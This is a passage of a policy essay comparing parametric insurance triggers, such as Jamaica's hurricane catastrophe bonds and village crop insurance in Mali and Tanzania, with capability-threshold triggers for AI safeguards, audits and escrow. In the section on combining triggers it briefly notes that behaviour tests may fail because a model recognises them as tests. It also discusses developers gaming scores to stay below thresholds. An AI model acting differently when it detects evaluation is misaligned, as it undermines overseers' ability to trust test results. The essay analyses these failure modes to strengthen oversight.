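The developer also bears all of C but only part of L. If it expects to pay for a tenth of the damage, the response saves it money only when P exceeds 10%. Even a company that applied the rule honestly would therefore wait until the danger was ten times as likely as the public should accept.

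### Jamaica's bonds on both sides of a threshold

Jamaica has seen how much can depend on a small difference in an index. In 2024 the World Bank issued a catastrophe bond that gave the government $150 million of hurricane cover for four seasons, at a cost of about $10.5 million a year. The contract divided the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own threshold for a storm's central pressure. Lower pressure usually means stronger winds. If a storm crossed a box with its pressure at or below that box's threshold, the bond would pay at least 30% of the cover, or $45 million, rising to 100% for more intense storms.

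Hurricane Beryl passed just off the southern coast that July, and the prime minister declared the whole island a disaster area. Insurance Journal reported that the storm crossed six of the boxes but did not reach the required pressure in any of them, so the bond paid nothing.

Accounts differ on how close Hurricane Beryl came to triggering a payout. An early analysis in Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe* put the pressure at 959 millibars when the storm was nearest, on a track through boxes that required 950 and 940 or lower. A neighbouring box required only 960, so a slightly different track might have produced a payout. Muir-Wood, by then at Moody's, said the reading was "one or two millibars too high in one or two zones", according to Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond*. If he is right, a reading one or two millibars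 lower would have triggered a payout of at least $45 million.

Ahmed and Rambarran (2024), in *World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible Cat Bond Trigger Conditions*, argued that such rigid conditions protected investors and left Jamaica exposed. They wrote for the V20, a group of finance ministers from countries vulnerable to climate change. Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection disagreed that the bond had failed. In Artemis' *Jamaica’s disaster insurance funds sufficient for Beryl despite no cat bond payout*, he pointed out that its designers meant it for losses expected about once in 42 years, while Beryl was only the fifth most damaging storm in 25 years. Jamaica had access to more than enough money from its other arrangements, including about $26.6 million from the Caribbean insurance pool.

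Meenan argues persuasively that Beryl was too small for this layer of cover, but his argument doesn't justify the size of the jump in the payout. If Jamaica deserved nothing at one pressure, it is hard to see why it deserved $45 million at a pressure one or two millibars lower.

Hurricane Melissa clearly met the trigger for Jamaica's bond when it struck the island at 892 millibars in October 2025. An outside firm confirmed the result nine days after landfall, and the World Bank (2025) then announced a full payout of $150 million based on the storm's pressure and path. But the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank estimated the physical damage at $8.8 billion, or 41% of the country's annual output, so the bond covered only about 1.7% of the damage.

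The government bought new cover in May 2026. The figures below come from Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2024* and the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026). The risk margin is the yearly return investors receive for risking their money.

| | 2024 bond | 2026 bond |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | $150 million | $200 million |
| Chance of a payout each year | 2.34% | 3.86% |
| Expected loss each year, as a share of cover | 1.5% | 2.48% |
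| Risk margin | 7% | 6.75% |
| Risk margin divided by expected loss | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Smallest payout | $45 million | $60 million |

The new bond looks much better for Jamaica, with a payout expected about once in 26 years at a slightly lower price per dollar of cover. World Bank officials had said after Beryl that a bond that paid more often would cost more. Stronger demand may have offset that, since 25 investors took part, up from 15. A different company also modelled the risk this time, so the higher chance of a payout may partly reflect the change of model rather than easier conditions. Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2026* describes the boxes as similar to the earlier ones. The minimum payout is still 30%, but the bond is larger, so the jump at the threshold has grown by $15 million.

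### Graded responses

A payout that starts from zero has no such jump. Suppose Jamaica's bond paid nothing at 965 millibars and 2% of the cover for each millibar below that, up to the full amount at 915. With $150 million of cover, Jamaica would receive $18 million at 959 millibars, and an error of one millibar would change the payment by $3 million. To fund the small payments, Jamaica would have to pay a higher premium or accept less for the worst storms. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (Ery and Koch, 2026) mentions research finding that earthquake bonds with payouts that rose in steps had less basis risk than all-or-nothing ones.

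AI developers can grade their responses in the same way, taking cheap precautions when the danger is low and more expensive ones as it rises. The cost rule then applies to each step separately. The numbers in this table are invented and based on a harm of $10 billion.

| Response | Total cost | Share of harm prevented | Probability at which the extra step is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | $5 million | 20% | 0.25% |
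| Monitoring and filters | $50 million | 50% | 1.5% |
| Both, plus a delay to build stronger protection | $1 billion | 90% | 24% |

As in the first example, the package of monitoring and filters costs $50 million and prevents half the harm, but its threshold has risen from 1% to 1.5%. The threshold is higher because monitoring alone already prevents a fifth of the harm for $5 million, so the other $45 million has to be worth spending to prevent an additional 30%. A developer with only one strong response should use it earlier than a developer that also has a mild one.

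Grading safeguards by score can also remove the reward for getting just below a threshold. In the earlier example, a developer could avoid $50 million of safeguards by lowering its score, at $2 million a point, without making the model safer. If the $50 million is spread evenly over 50 points, each point saves only $1 million, so lowering the score this way loses money. But if it is spread over 20 points, each point saves $2.5 million, and every developer in the graded range gains from gaming the score, including those far from the bottom. Grading over too few points may therefore be worse than a single threshold. Some responses can't be graded, such as publishing a model's weights, which a company either does or doesn't do.

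### Safety margins and Anthropic's decision of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, than it had used for any earlier model, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that its policy at the time required these safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one. According to the report, Anthropic had been able to rule out the need for ASL-3 for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but had started preparing the safeguards then because it expected the next models to come closer to a threshold.

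The new safeguards included filters that checked requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic designed the filters to stop long sequences of assistance, not to block single facts that anyone could look up. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights from theft. One limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy a file as large as the weights.

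This decision fits the cost rule well, because even a small probability of a very large harm justifies a response that is fairly cheap and reversible. The filters made the model moderately more expensive to run and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, but Anthropic could remove them if it later found that the model was below the threshold.

The same announcement ruled out the next level, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before releasing an ASL-3 model, but had not published a definition. A spokesperson replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy. Either way, without a published definition, outsiders could not check how far below ASL-4 the model was.

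A safety margin quantifies how far below the danger level a trigger should fire. Suppose a model is dangerous at a true score of 50, and test results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. A trigger set at 50 misses half of the models that are exactly at the danger level, while one set at 45 misses only about 5% of them. But a harmless model with a true score of 46 sets off the lower trigger about 63% of the time.

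The margin should be wider if models improve between tests. If scores rise a point a month and tests are six months apart, the trigger would have to be set at about 39 to give the same protection just before the next test. The right margin also depends on how much the testers may have underestimated the model.

A margin protects against a noisy measurement but does little when a test measures the wrong thing. Malawi's first estimate was about 1.5% of the number needed for a payout, and no reasonable margin would have covered an error that large. Catching that kind of error requires another source of evidence.

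### Combining two triggers

Suppose trigger A catches 80% of harmful releases and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, while trigger B catches 70% and wrongly flags 5%. If their errors are independent and either trigger is enough to start the response, a harm gets through only when both miss it:

0.20 × 0.30 = 6%

A harmless release escapes only if neither trigger flags it, so the false-alarm rate rises to

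1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%

If both triggers must fire before a response, the hit rate falls to 56% (0.80 × 0.70) and false alarms almost disappear. The last two columns assume 1,000 releases, of which 10 are harmful.

| Arrangement | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Releases flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 80% | 10% | 107 | 7% |
| B alone | 70% | 5% | 57 | 12% |
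| Either is enough | 94% | 14.5% | 153 | 6% |
| Both required | 56% | 0.5% | 11 | 53% |

It makes sense to require both triggers for a drastic response, such as withdrawing a product that many people use, and to accept either one for a response that causes little disruption. Rules often combine triggers even when nobody describes them that way. If a law requires testing only above a compute threshold and safeguards only after a bad test result, a dangerous model has to set off both triggers before the safeguards apply.

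Independence is the weak point in this arithmetic. If B misses every harmful release that A misses, accepting either trigger still leaves 20% of harms undetected, and the only effect of adding B may be more false alarms. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, the share that gets through is

0.20 × 0.30 + 0.5 × √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 15%

which is much closer to 20% than to 6%. Two written biology exams probably have highly correlated errors, because neither tests whether a user can do the laboratory work. Two behaviour tests may both fail because the model recognises them as tests. A mediocre trigger that fails for different reasons can be more useful than a good one of the same kind. If B caught only 50% of harms but its errors were independent of A's, 10% would get through.

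Ahmed and Rambarran's proposal for Jamaica was also a combined trigger. They wanted the World Bank to add "soft" conditions, such as a declared state of emergency, to the "hard" pressure readings, as it already does in one of its emergency credit lines. If either condition had been enough, Beryl would probably have produced a payout, since the government had declared a disaster. But because the government controls that declaration, investors would have charged more or insisted on both conditions, in which case Beryl would still have produced no payout.

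### Two scales in Mali

Cotton growers in Mali faced this conflict between accuracy and resistance to manipulation. Researchers offered them insurance tied to average harvests across about ten neighbouring villages. The growers' leaders asked for an index based on their own village instead, because one village could have a terrible year while the average stayed normal. Insurers would not accept a single-village index, because 20 to 30 neighbours, many of them related, could agree to underreport a harvest or neglect their fields.

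Ghada Elabed and colleagues designed insurance that used both village and area harvests, according to a brief from I4 (2014), a research initiative on index insurance. In the original proposal, a village would qualify for a payout when its harvest fell below 750 kilograms per hectare, but only if the wider area's harvest was also below 900. The chance that a village with a poor harvest would go unpaid fell from 45% to 7% at the same premium.

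Requiring both triggers causes many more misses in the table above but not here, because the village harvest is a far better guide to the village's loss and the wider threshold is lenient enough that it seldom blocks a genuine claim.

The field evidence is more limited than the calculation. In 2011, 16 of 58 cooperatives bought the insurance, most likely helped by temporary discounts, and a military coup ended the project early the next year. The researchers moved to Burkina Faso. *Using Index Insurance to Promote Investment* (AMA Innovation Lab, 2017) says that two-threshold insurance would have paid correctly 85% of the time.

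An AI version could pair a developer's own test, which is detailed but easy to influence, with one whose questions the developer has never seen. In Mali, the wider index is used to veto false claims because farmers gain when the trigger fires. AI developers gain when it doesn't, so the hidden test must be able to trigger the response on its own. Suppose the threshold is 50, and a model scores 40 on the published half of a test and 55 on the hidden half. If the safeguards require both scores to be high, they won't be triggered, and the developer will still benefit from any training it did for the published questions. If the halves were equally difficult to begin with, the 15-point gap also roughly measures the effect of that training.

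Evaluators have to keep writing new questions for hidden tests, because a developer that runs the model can usually record the ones already used. Outsiders also can't look for flaws in a test they can't see, which was ActionAid's complaint about the "black box" in Malawi.

### Audits on request

Another remedy is to rely on the cheap index in ordinary years and inspect the crop when policyholders think the index has failed. In *Improving the quality of index insurance with a satellite-based conditional audit contract*, Flatnes, Carter and Mercovich (2018) tested the idea on ten years of harvests reported by 323 Tanzanian rice farmers. Under the contract, farmers could ask for an audit, in which an expert cuts and weighs samples of the crop. If the audit confirmed a larger loss than the index showed, the insurer would pay for both the loss and the audit. Otherwise, the farmers would pay for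 the audit, which would discourage hopeless requests.

The satellite index detected 22 of 25 loss-making seasons but estimated their severity poorly. In the four worst seasons, losses exceeded 25%, but the index never predicted a loss above 20%. Audits corrected the largest of these errors but not false alarms, because farmers don't request audits after receiving payments they weren't owed.

If audits were free, farmers should request one after any underpayment, but as the cost rises, they should request them only for larger gaps. When each audit cost 10% of the sum insured and farmers requested one only for gaps above 10% of a normal harvest, the measured shortfall in bad years fell from 79% to 43% of what an ideal area index would have paid. But if farmers requested audits over trivial gaps, the extra premium could leave them worse off than with no audits. Flatnes and colleagues estimated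 that 36% of farmers would buy the audited contract, compared with 22% or 27% (they give both figures) for the satellite index alone, though these figures come from simulations rather than actual sales.

A pilot project in Tanzania wrote a similar rule into a real insurance contract. Farmers could complain by text message, and the insurer had to send an auditor if more than 30% of them did. The index would still have missed severe losses 13% of the time, according to AMA Innovation Lab's *An Audit Rule to Protect Farmers in Case an Insurance Index Fails*. For Zambia, IRI, a climate research institute at Columbia University, estimated that audits would raise the share of farmers' past risks covered by insurance from about 30% to 50–60% and increase claims by about 25%.

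AI incident reports could start an audit in the same way. If a customer, employee or outside researcher reported that a model had done something its tests had not predicted, an independent evaluator would examine it. The rule about complaints would have to change, because 30% of farmers notice a drought, while a dangerous failure may have only one witness. A single credible report of a severe event should be enough. The person who reports it also shouldn't have to pay if the audit finds nothing, since an employee has much less to gain from an audit than a farmer with a ruined crop.

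Unlike rice farmers, who can see that their crop has failed, people harmed by AI may not know that a model was involved. Scheduled audits help because nobody has to complain first. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But a company could release two or three models between annual audits. Anthropic, for example, went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 between June and November 2026. Audits after serious incidents would fill some of that gap.

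### Escrow and reserve funds

Reti and Weil suggest an escrow for AI catastrophe bonds that would separate the trigger from the payment. The money would be safe even if the developer went bankrupt before the court ruled, but victims would not be paid any sooner.

The same arrangement could work better for safeguards. A bad score would start a temporary hold on a release, and an outside evaluator would then decide whether the full response was necessary. Say a hold costs $5 million a week and the review takes four weeks. If 7% of flags are right and the full response costs $50 million, the average cost per flag is

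$20 million + 0.07 × $50 million = $23.5 million

which is less than half the cost of responding fully every time. After about nine weeks of review, the saving is gone. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes and has enough access to reach a conclusion, which METR's experience with edited summaries and removed evidence shows developers don't always give.

Reserve funds compensate for harms that the trigger missed. The R4 Rural Resilience Programme compensated insured farmers in Ethiopia and Senegal in 2015 when its trigger had not matched their losses, according to ODI, a British research institute. ODI stresses that somebody has to decide in advance who pays for such mistakes. Some insurers instead make a voluntary payment after an obvious failure. MRR Innovation Lab's *Innovations in Index Insurance* objects that farmers can't count on getting one the next time.

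AI developers could pay into a fund for people who are harmed when no trigger fires and can't prove a company liable. The fund could cover everyday harms such as fraud, but a catastrophe would soon empty it. If every developer paid the same amount, each would also have less reason to be careful, so contributions should depend on each company's record. The closest equivalent in prevention is being ready to respond when a trigger misses a harm, for example by withdrawing the model quickly.

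### Certified limits on basis risk

Farmers can hardly judge an index before they buy, and they learn about its quality only in the rare years when they suffer a loss. In *Index-based weather insurance for developing countries*, Carter, de Janvry and colleagues (2014) warn that an insurer may therefore find it more profitable to sell a poor contract than to invest in a good one. They want governments to certify that basis risk is below a set limit, or at least to make insurers disclose it.

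Carter and colleagues' argument applies well to AI safety tests, where the public is in a similar position. A certifier might require that a trigger miss no more than 10% of the harms it covers, with a separate limit on false alarms so that nobody could meet the first limit by flagging everything. The certifier could show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10% only if the trigger caught 29 harms in a row, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. Collecting that many cases is feasible for fraud, but waiting for 29 catastrophes would be unacceptable.

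Evaluators could train models to have a dangerous ability or habit, then check whether the developer's tests find it. This would expose tests that miss obvious dangers. It would reveal less about dangers that arise by accident, which may look quite different from anything an evaluator would plant.

Back-testing takes less effort and could start now. Insurers back-test an index by comparing the years that farmers remember as bad with the years in which the index would have triggered a payout. A regulator could take recorded AI incidents, such as the breach at Hugging Face, and check which existing triggers would have fired beforehand. This would show obvious gaps in the current triggers, though the records are too incomplete for the result to support a certificate.

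### Whether audits bring back the delay

Adding audits seems to give up the main advantages of an index. MRR Innovation Lab notes that frequent audits would undercut the cost savings. Delay is an equally serious concern for AI, because a model may be out of date before a careful review ends.

How serious the objection is depends on what happens during the audit. In the Tanzanian design, farmers still receive whatever the satellite index shows they are owed, and the audit can only add to it. The audit doesn't slow ordinary claims, and without it a farmer the index missed would get nothing. An AI rule could copy this by applying safeguards as soon as a trigger fires and letting an audit extend or remove them later. The safeguards would bind the developer while it waited, which would give it a reason to cooperate with the auditor.

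If safeguards start only after an audit confirms the danger, the public bears the risk of any delay. The developer gains from slowing the audit, which it could do by taking a long time to answer questions. A deadline after which the safeguards apply automatically would remove most of that advantage.

None of this helps with an irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights. In those cases, the review has to finish before release, even if that delays models that turn out to be harmless.
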